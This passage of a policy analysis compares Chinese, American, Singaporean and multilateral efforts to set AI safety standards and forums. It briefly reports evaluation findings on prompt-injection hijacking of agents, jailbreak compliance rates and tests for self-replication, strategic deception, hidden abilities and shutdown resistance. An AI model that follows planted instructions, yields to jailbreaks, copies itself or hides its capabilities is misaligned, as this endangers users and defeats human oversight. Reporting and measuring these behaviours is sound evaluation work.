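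Other entries on TC260's list would be harder to adopt internationally. Under supply-chain risks, TC260 complains that "individual countries" use export controls to cut off chips and software, a clear reference to the United States. It also counts a model's output of illegal information as a safety failure, and under Chinese law that includes a good deal of political speech.

TC260 asks regulators to grade a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and to match the safeguards to the grade. This sorts systems without testing them, so two regulators could grade the same model differently without either making a mistake. Separate standards are supposed to supply the tests. In January 2025, TC260 circulated a draft "AI safety standards system", a list of the standards it expected to need. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), published by the Beijing AI safety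 organisation Concordia AI, reported that the standards plans of that period included frontier risks.

Work since then has focused more on everyday risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists TC260's priorities for 2026, which include grading AI applications, chatbots that imitate people, agent safety, guardrails and personal data. A Chinese report on agents proposed eight new standards, including one on security testing, but it dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and cascading failures, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

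### What Chinese developers must already do

The framework is not law, but Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, which gives companies a reason to follow it before they are required to.

One part of the Chinese system is compulsory. A company must file a security assessment with the authorities before offering a generative AI service to the public, and a 2024 TC260 document set numerical pass marks for the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When its staff check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers by hand, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

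A model can meet the first threshold with 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for insults or banned slogans, but it would be too lenient for instructions on making a nerve agent. The assessment covers what a model will write, using questions written mostly by the company itself, and does not measure how well the model can break into a network. Compliance Week argues that China could extend the filing to dangerous capabilities without any new legal theory, because it would need only standards that define what triggers a review and what evidence developers must submit.

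China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies as saying that companies will assess their own compliance, third parties will verify it and regulators will carry out spot checks. In the same article, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, concedes that China still lacks routine professional testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

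### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A developer may release a model that stays below the yellow line and monitor it as usual. The developer must strengthen safeguards and control the release of a model that crosses the yellow line, and must suspend development or deployment of one that crosses the red line.

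The laboratory's first technical report tested recent models against the lines in seven areas and found that none crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking or for AI research without human control. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February. The updated tests cover hacking, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. In a new self-replication scenario, an agent tries to copy itself with limited resources. The update does not reassess biological and chemical weapons, the area where the first report's findings were least certain.

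Other countries could adopt this design more easily than TC260's, since a reader can dispute where a line lies or rerun a test. The laboratory's independence is a weaker point, because it builds its own language models and so tests its competitors. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety whose vice-chairs come from the Ministry of Public Security's research institute, the national computer emergency centre and two other state bodies. The NSA's engineers were in a similar position when they edited the standard for their own ciphers. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou proposed exploring international mutual recognition of evaluation results, which would require the group to convince foreigners of its independence.

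### The World Internet Conference's annual report

A second Chinese route is to publish expert reports with foreign contributors. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of the Chinese government's annual internet summit, released *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* at its November meeting in Wuzhen (Xia, 2026, *2026 Wuzhen Summit Yields Rich Results*). During drafting, the World Internet Conference (2026) said it would incorporate experts' suggestions and make the report an annual series to build "global consensus" on safe frontier AI development.

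The World Internet Conference recruited individual researchers and Chinese organisations for the previous year's report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. Its list of contributors begins with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, followed by organisations including Alibaba Cloud, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a government think tank for information technology.

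Britain does much the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose secretariat is the UK AI Security Institute, draws on experts from many countries, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. In both cases foreign experts can improve the text and make it more credible, but they do not commit their governments to anything. Siemens put money into TD-SCDMA and Brazil rewrote the Japanese television standard, so both had much more to lose if the standard went unused than a professor who contributes a chapter to a report.

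The conference does not write standards. In *Let AI Move Towards Openness* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Hu Naying of CAICT, who contributed to the 2025 report, said that bodies such as the ITU produce technical specifications and gatherings such as Wuzhen build agreement around them. On that view, the report helps build agreement on a standard that another body will write.

### Singapore's proposal in ISO and IEC

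In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, directly to SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1. It is part of an existing series of documents on AI testing. Because it is a new proposal rather than a finished text on the fast track, other national bodies can change it during drafting, before they have a reason to defend or attack it. Drafting and ballots still lie ahead, and ISO standards commonly take about three years.

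In 2024, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source tool for running benchmarks and attacks on language models. The country's safety institute has led or published much of the international network's joint testing. In 2023, Singapore and NIST mapped their voluntary AI governance frameworks onto each other so that companies could see which steps satisfied both.

A small state also arouses less suspicion. Singapore has no leading frontier developer to protect, and no one expects it to compel other countries to do anything. That may help a proposal get through the committee, but it won't get developers to adopt the standard. Singapore's market is too small to matter much to them, and TD-SCDMA showed that official approval doesn't guarantee adoption.

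### CAISI's scores for Chinese models

The American contribution comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. In January 2026 it published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, as does the network's *Best Practice*, and it is the closest American text to a standard. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have attracted far more attention than the guide.

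In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to examine Chinese frontier models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and for censorship. On 30 September the centre published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its updated version R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The main findings were:

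- **Ability.** The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost.** One American model reached similar performance for 35 per cent less on average, across 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- **Jailbreaks.** With a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, and the American models with 8 per cent.
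- **Politics.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of what CAISI called inaccurate and misleading party narratives.

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier, a wider gap than DeepSeek's own figures had suggested. CAISI's nine benchmarks included private questions, which DeepSeek cannot check.

The 2025 report was clearly political. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, presented it as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Some open-source developers objected that CAISI had found no back door in the models and had confused ordinary weaknesses, price and political content with security. The 12-fold and 94 per cent figures are the ones that matter for safety, and the cost comparison does not belong in a safety evaluation.

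The jailbreak result also depends on the test protocol. With ten independent attempts at each request, an 8 per cent success rate could rise to as much as 57 per cent (1 − 0.92¹⁰). The American models would still be much safer than DeepSeek's, but by less than a factor of twelve.

Some American models have also resisted attacks poorly. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco attacked several models with 50 harmful prompts. DeepSeek R1 failed to block any of them, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96 per cent and OpenAI's o1-preview on 26 per cent. These models are now old, but the comparison still suggests that a developer's effort on safeguards matters more than its nationality.

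To its credit, CAISI compared models side by side, reported numerical results, and included an American open model, gpt-oss. DeepSeek publishes its models, so any government can download them and repeat the public tests. A Chinese laboratory could do the same with gpt-oss.

### Shared words and separate tests

The texts overlap most on the dangers of capable agents. TC260, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI all worry about models that help attackers break into computers. TC260 and the laboratory also list deception and loss of control as risks, and the British and American institutes have studied these for years. A joint test of whether an agent resists shutdown or attacks systems outside its task would therefore not require either government to adopt a foreign idea of harm.

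Chinese and American standards use the same term but set opposite requirements for political content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and TC260's framework extends it to illegal speech. CAISI counts repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives as a shortcoming. A model that gives Beijing's official account of Taiwan can therefore pass the Chinese content test and score lower on the American one. Better testing methods will not reconcile these results, so an agreement would have to exclude political content.

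The proposals differ in the thresholds they set. TC260 sorts systems by grade, the Shanghai laboratory sets limits that should halt a project if crossed, and CAISI ranks models against one another without specifying what score is too dangerous. A ranking is useful to a buyer, but knowing that one model is eight months behind another does little to help a government decide whether to stop a release.

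The texts that governments promote most cover elicitation in the least detail. TC260 warns that models may hide their abilities during tests, but leaves how to detect this to later standards. CAISI's draft guide and the Shanghai reports describe test set-ups in more detail. All three sides endorse independent checks but mean different things by them. The Chinese framework relies on auditors and regulators inside China, CAISI tests foreign models itself, and American companies submit their models to CAISI under voluntary agreements.

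### How the proposals compare with WAPI and its successors

| Proposal | Is use compulsory? | What can outsiders inspect? | Who wrote it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's framework 3.0 | No, but regulators can judge firms by it | The full text, in Chinese and English | Chinese agencies, institutes and firms |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | No | Thresholds and published results | The laboratory and Concordia AI |
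| World Internet Conference reports | No | The published reports | Mostly Chinese experts, with some foreigners |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | No | Drafts, through national bodies | Singapore first, then SC 42's members |
| CAISI's evaluations | No | Public benchmarks, but not private ones | CAISI, with American universities and agencies |

No government has repeated China's 2003 WAPI decree. A foreign company need not adopt any of these texts to sell in its own market or a third country, so the reason Intel, Broadcom and the US government united against WAPI no longer applies. Foreign firms that want to offer a chatbot in China must still complete a filing, but American developers have little reason to oppose it because few of them sell there.

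China's standards committee TC260 publishes its AI safety framework in English, whereas in 2004 foreigners could not see the cipher in WAPI, China's wireless security standard. In the United States, CAISI uses private benchmarks, so foreign readers can see its results but not the test questions. Delegates to SC 27, the international committee for security standards, were in roughly the same position with the Simon and Speck ciphers. They could see the designs and the NSA's security claims, but not the analysis behind them.

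Singapore's proposal is the only one that includes other countries in the drafting from the start. Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) names only Chinese organisations as drafters, working under the guidance of the internet regulator. TC260 calls for countries to align their technical standards and recommends doing so through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). But other countries would then join only after the text was written, much as TD-SCDMA was already drafted when it reached 3GPP members.

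There is little evidence that any of the five has been used abroad. The best evidence is indirect. Jack Clark remarked that the Shanghai laboratory's results resembled Anthropic's, but similar results do not mean that either has adopted the other's tests.

### Do Chinese developers do what the texts ask?

A government that promotes a safety standard abroad can expect questions about whether its own companies follow it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses and being more transparent. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report* recognised these commitments.

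Public evidence of follow-through is patchier. The American evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies at the end of 2025, and none was Chinese. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave DeepSeek a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

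The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed in the same index, and the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. A company can test thoroughly without publishing the results, and Chinese companies submit their assessments to a regulator. But those filings mostly concern content, and foreign governments cannot see them, so the filings give those governments no reason to trust a Chinese certificate.

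Chinese officials are clearly paying more attention to extreme AI risks. In a July 2026 speech excerpted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI, has an interest in showing that Beijing would co-operate, and its memo collects encouraging statements rather than audits. According to a more detached paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the experts behind China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes also "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks".

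Some companies have begun to act. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter for September and October 2026 include a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on hacking in Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks at 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

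Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese policy, but it has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of Chinese models. Its platform also provides a common standard and independent checks, both of which developers' self-assessments lack, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. That criticism applies to American companies as well as Chinese ones.

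## The choice of forum: from New IP to the World AI Cooperation Organization

Where a sponsor submits a design can affect whether it is approved. One ISO/IEC subcommittee rejected the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers, while another approved them for a narrower use. A government that wants other countries to accept an AI safety standard can now take it to at least four bodies with very different members. China has chosen a forum based on its membership before, when Huawei and Chinese state bodies took New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, to the ITU in 2019.

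### New IP at the ITU

The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each connected device an address and sets how packets of data are labelled so that networks can pass them on. It does not guarantee that a packet will arrive, or when. In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry told an ITU advisory group in Geneva that IP would not be good enough for uses such as remote surgery and holographic calls. They wanted the ITU to start designing a successor, New IP, which would guarantee delivery times, allow addresses of different lengths and build security checks into the network.

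The obvious place for such a proposal was the IETF, which has maintained the protocol since the 1980s and where Huawei's engineers were already active. But people join the IETF as individuals, nobody votes, and governments have no formal role. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus and running code", so a proposer has to convince network engineers that a problem exists and show them something that works. New IP was mostly a set of requirements and a research programme.

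The ITU suited New IP better than the IETF did. A Chinese ministry could speak there as a member, and the ITU's study groups were used to designing a system from a list of requirements. An engineer from Huawei's American research arm already chaired an ITU group on the networks of 2030, which had spent more than a year collecting such requirements. ITU standards also carry weight with governments of poorer countries, few of which send engineers to the IETF.

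Few outsiders noticed the proposal until the *Financial Times* described it in March 2020. Western delegates told the newspaper that New IP would give state-run operators fine-grained control over what citizens did online, including a command to cut off a particular address. Huawei replied that it was meeting technical needs and had built no such control into the design.

In its formal answer that month, the IETF objected on engineering grounds. It argued that the sponsors had not shown why existing protocols could not meet the new needs, that IP already connected very different kinds of networks, and that its own groups were working on guaranteed delivery times. It added that a separately designed replacement would split the internet into disconnected networks. The slow move to IPv6, the IETF's successor to the version of IP in general use, made the proposal look even less practical. More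 than twenty years after the IETF published IPv6, only about a third of Google's users had it.

New IP never reached a final ballot. ITU study groups try to work by consensus, and with the United States and several European governments opposed, they did not take up the redesign. The sponsors dropped the name, and some of the ideas came back in smaller proposals. Governments have a say in the ITU, so China's ministry had a voice there, but so did the governments that opposed the plan.

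The choice of forum probably also made New IP somewhat less credible. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, repeats a common criticism that the ITU's loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and says that some major American companies have stopped taking part. Critics who already believed that New IP was about state control could cite its sponsors' preference for a body of states as evidence. In 3GPP, by contrast, Huawei had to defend its polar codes against Qualcomm and Ericsson, and every 5G phone now uses them.

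### Four places to settle an AI standard

The joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC (SC 42) has the broadest working membership. In August 2024 it had 39 participating countries and 26 observers, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Rwanda. It had published 31 standards and was drafting 35 more, on subjects such as terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. Each participating country has one vote. SC 42 has no testing laboratory, and its members are general standards organisations, most of which know less about AI than the government institutes that test models. It also relies on its members to propose work, and Singapore's proposal for testing generative AI came only in April 2026.

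The international network of AI safety institutes, now called NAAIMES, is smaller and more expert. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, and in 2025 they dropped "safety" from its name. China is not a member. The members agree on texts without a formal ballot like ISO's, and most of their institutes can run tests, as the joint exercises showed.

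China created the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists eight later members, bringing the total to 37. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. No member of the G7, the group of large Western economies and Japan, has joined, and China is the only member with leading AI developers. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network.

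Magliveras, a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article in Magliveras (2026). Any state may apply to join. The organisation may deal only with civilian AI, and its functions include aligning members' "technical standards". A Council of all members decides by consensus, or failing that by two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members make a quorum. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 of them could pass a decision. (Magliveras says 13, which is just under two-thirds of 20.)

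The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members, a single vote could carry a decision. That would require one of the two members present to abstain, but even without an abstention, two governments could make decisions for a world organisation. The Council may also accept money from companies and individuals, provided it doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. If WAICO approved safety tests, an AI developer could therefore help fund the body judging its products.

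| Forum | Members | How it decides | Technical staff | Output so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 39 participating countries in 2024, including the US and China | Ballots, one vote per country | Delegates from national bodies, many of them from companies | General AI standards; a test standard for generative AI in preparation |
| NAAIMES | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Agreement among members | Government institutes that test models | Joint tests and a guide to automated testing |
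| WAICO | 29 signatories in July 2026, later 37; no G7 country | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | A secretariat still taking shape | A founding agreement |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Mostly in agencies that do not lead the talks | A channel for reporting incidents |

WAICO's priorities suggest that standards will not come first. SESEC lists them as training and technology sharing, matching the supply of AI with demand, and supporting the United Nations. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. At the conference that followed the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for mutually recognised standards covering model testing, according to Caixin Global. WAICO, which sits outside the UN system, has not published any.

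### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

U.S. and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of U.S. administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without agencies that could test or regulate AI models.

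Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a page from CISS at China's Tsinghua University. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted in July that the United States had published no matching statement.

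The first round of the AI dialogue took place in New York in September as part of the two countries' regular trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Relations were poor. On 8 September, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. Beijing called the charge groundless.

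After the leaders' summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the Chinese side had agreed to the term. But the Chinese statement called the talks the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

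Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines give reason for caution. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

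On 10 November, before the third meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been modest, because each side could describe its methods without revealing its test questions or changing its rules. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

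The next day Bessent announced a different result. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The article cites no written text of the agreement. Neither government has announced a shared test, a common threshold, an exchange of test results or a promise to accept each other's findings. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

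Mistrust explains some of this, but Asia Society identifies a second obstacle, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. CAISI has most of the American government's civilian testers and agreements with five leading developers, but it cannot approve or block a release. In June, officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. Energy Department laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Bessent leads the talks from the Treasury, which has a small AI staff. In China, several ministries have a claim on the subject, and no single body has clear authority to judge frontier risks.

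American secrecy adds to the difficulty. A June 2026 executive order created a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which American models need government review. The United States could not share that benchmark with China without revealing what it considers dangerous, and perhaps what its own cyber forces can do. Asia Society suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear misuse may be easier to discuss in technical exchanges, because neither government wants such knowledge to reach third parties.

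### Three memberships, scored in 2024

The 2024 policy paper on safety institutes anticipated much of this argument about membership. It compared three groups of countries that might write standards for frontier AI: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI safety by ten mostly rich democracies and the EU; those signatories plus China, or the United States and China alone; and the full membership of SC 42. It judged each group on responsiveness (speed and readiness to revise a standard), legitimacy (breadth of participation and endorsement), and technical expertise.

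| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| United States and China, with or without allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The paper's prediction about the United States and China was its most accurate. It predicted that they would find common ground on incident response, and a channel for incidents is the main thing they have agreed on. Its view of how their expertise would help was too optimistic, because it was based on American and Chinese testing institutes negotiating with each other. Treasury and trade officials have led the talks instead, and a country's skill in testing models helps little when its testers aren't in the negotiations.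 The paper also suggested, too early by about a year and a half, that preparations for the February 2025 Paris summit might bring the two countries together.

The like-minded states have been slower than their score suggests. Their institutes began joint tests in 2024 but did not agree on a common guide until 2026, and that guide does not cover AI agents. The paper predicted that these states would manage safety thresholds because they shared values and an appetite for risk, but their network has not set any. American policy also changed under Trump, as the warning about regulation at Shenzhen showed, and a small group can move quickly only while its largest member agrees with the others.

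SC 42's low score for speed looks right, since Singapore's proposal will not become a standard until 2029 if it takes the usual three years. SC 42's low score for expertise is easier to change. Singapore's institute has helped lead the network's joint tests, and the paper recommended that institutes advise their national bodies and seek places for their staff in SC 42's working groups.

The scores for legitimacy are harder to test, partly because none of the three groups has yet produced a frontier safety standard that anyone could refuse. A single score also doesn't show whose approval counts. A standard agreed among the like-minded states might satisfy a Canadian regulator but have no legitimacy for a Chinese one. WAICO illustrates this problem because it fits none of the paper's groups. It is open to every state, as SC 42 is, but the countries that build most frontier models outside China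 have not joined.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, explain why WAICO might still attract many states. They compared it with 14 other international bodies, laws and declarations on AI. The Western-led ones focus on rights and safety and mostly admit countries that share their values, while WAICO focuses on development and is open to any state. Their June draft, which appeared a month before the signing, gave WAICO one point out of five for formal organisation. The agreement has since added a charter, voting rules and a list of members, and provides for a budget and a secretariat, though nobody has yet seen WAICO decide anything.

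### What approval by friends tells outsiders

A sponsor that picks a sympathetic forum improves its chances of recognition, but that forum's approval gives absent countries less reason to accept the standard. If all 37 states ratified the WAICO agreement, 25 would make a quorum, and China and 16 others could approve a Chinese safety test after consensus failed. Many of the states want training places and open models from China. An American official would expect the test to pass whether or not it was any good, and so would learn little about its quality from the approval.

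Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a proposed test is as likely to be sound as unsound. If a friendly forum approves 95 per cent of sound tests and 80 per cent of unsound ones, its approval raises the outsider's confidence that the test is sound from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.75). If a mixed forum that includes rivals approves 60 per cent of sound tests and 10 per cent of unsound ones, its approval raises that confidence to 86 per cent (0.60 ÷ 0.70). However, the sponsor of a sound test then faces a 40 per cent chance of rejection, instead of 5 per cent.

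A country that is absent from the negotiations also cannot change the text before approval, unlike Brazil with Japanese television. China has this problem with the network's guidance, and the United States would have it with a WAICO standard.

A friendly forum can still be useful despite this trade-off. China may mainly want the forum's members to use a standard, and adoption by 37 countries would be worthwhile for one that has had little foreign use so far. A sponsor can also start in a friendly forum and then take its standard to a broader one. Microsoft took its document format through Ecma before the ISO ballot, and the 2024 paper suggests that like-minded states could later submit their standards to SC 42. China could do the same with a WAICO text. Kenya, which belongs to both WAICO and the network, could press for the two drafts to match before either was submitted.

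Signatures are also a poor guide to how many members would apply a standard. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, a hostile Australian commentary, cites the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries took it up, even among those that wanted binding rules. WAICO already has more support, but joining it committed its members to little beyond their subscriptions.

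### Forums the early movers built

Defenders of WAICO can reply that every established forum began as one friendly to its founders. European states founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraphs. The IETF grew out of a 1986 meeting of researchers funded by the US government. American officials hosted the launch of the safety institutes' network, and its founders chose who would join. On this view, critics object to WAICO only because China arrived late and built its own forum. The political scientists Morse and Keohane use the term "competitive regime creation" for cases where states unhappy with existing bodies set up new ones to contest their rules, and Guey and colleagues place WAICO in that tradition.

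The history is correct, and China had real grievances. The United States kept three Chinese WAPI experts out of the Orlando meeting in 2004. The reply is strongest against the network, which China cannot join by its own decision alone. WAICO has a better claim to openness than the network under the WTO's principles for international standards, since any state can apply and most of its members are developing countries. Its Council still has to approve each applicant, but an American refusal to apply would not make it a closed body.

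The reply is weaker against SC 42 and 3GPP. Western countries shaped the rules of both, yet SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing, and Chinese firms that joined 3GPP late now win parts of its specifications against established members. Latecomers to both forums have changed texts that incumbents wanted to keep. WAICO's voting rule would give Canada or Japan the same vote as China, but no country with a rival AI industry has joined, so its Council has yet to face a serious objection to a Chinese draft.

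## What would make developers and governments use a shared AI standard

WAICO, SC 42 and the network of institutes can approve an AI safety test, but they cannot make developers take it. A safety test has no network effects, so a developer that skips it loses no customers. Taking it costs money, may delay a release and may produce an embarrassing score. Someone else, such as a legislator, a large customer, an insurer or a foreign regulator, therefore has to give developers a reason to use a shared test.

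### Laws that point to a standard

European lawmakers have a well-tried way of getting companies to follow voluntary specifications. The law on toys, for example, sets general safety requirements, and European standards bodies write the details. A manufacturer that follows such a *harmonised standard* receives a *presumption of conformity*, meaning regulators must treat the toy as legal unless they find evidence that it is not. A manufacturer may prove safety in another way, but that usually costs more.

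The EU's AI Act extends this method to general-purpose models. Since August 2025 their makers have had to document them, and makers of the most powerful models have also had to evaluate them for severe risks. No harmonised standard for these duties existed, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may rely on the code to show that they comply until a harmonised standard appears. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, but signatories know what regulators will look for, while other companies have to justify their own methods. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

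OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and no leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The code asks for state-of-the-art evaluations without naming any, so two signatories can comply with different tests. If a later version named a shared test, signatories would gain legal certainty by using it. A company could still avoid the test by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

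Three US states have frontier AI safety laws that use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), New York amended its RAISE Act to match it more closely, and Illinois followed in 2026. The laws place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The New York and Illinois laws define these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

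| Rule | Starts | Routine outside check | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

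All three state laws mention outside standards, but none names a standard or requires a company to adopt one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and the other two laws have nearly the same clause. A developer could therefore comply by explaining that it follows very few standards.

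All three states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a promise becomes binding once the developer includes it there. If a developer writes in its framework that it will run a particular international test before each release, it has to do so. This gives a shared standard some legal force, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The fines are small too, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

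Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world. New York also forbids large developers from operating a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists owners and contacts but not test results, which legislators could add later.

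Illinois will let a company comply by meeting a federal rule that is at least as strict, but not by meeting a foreign one. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as compliant with one of the bill's duties if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's code. The developer could then use the same document in Illinois and the EU, but the law that passed does not contain that clause.

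### Who checks the developer

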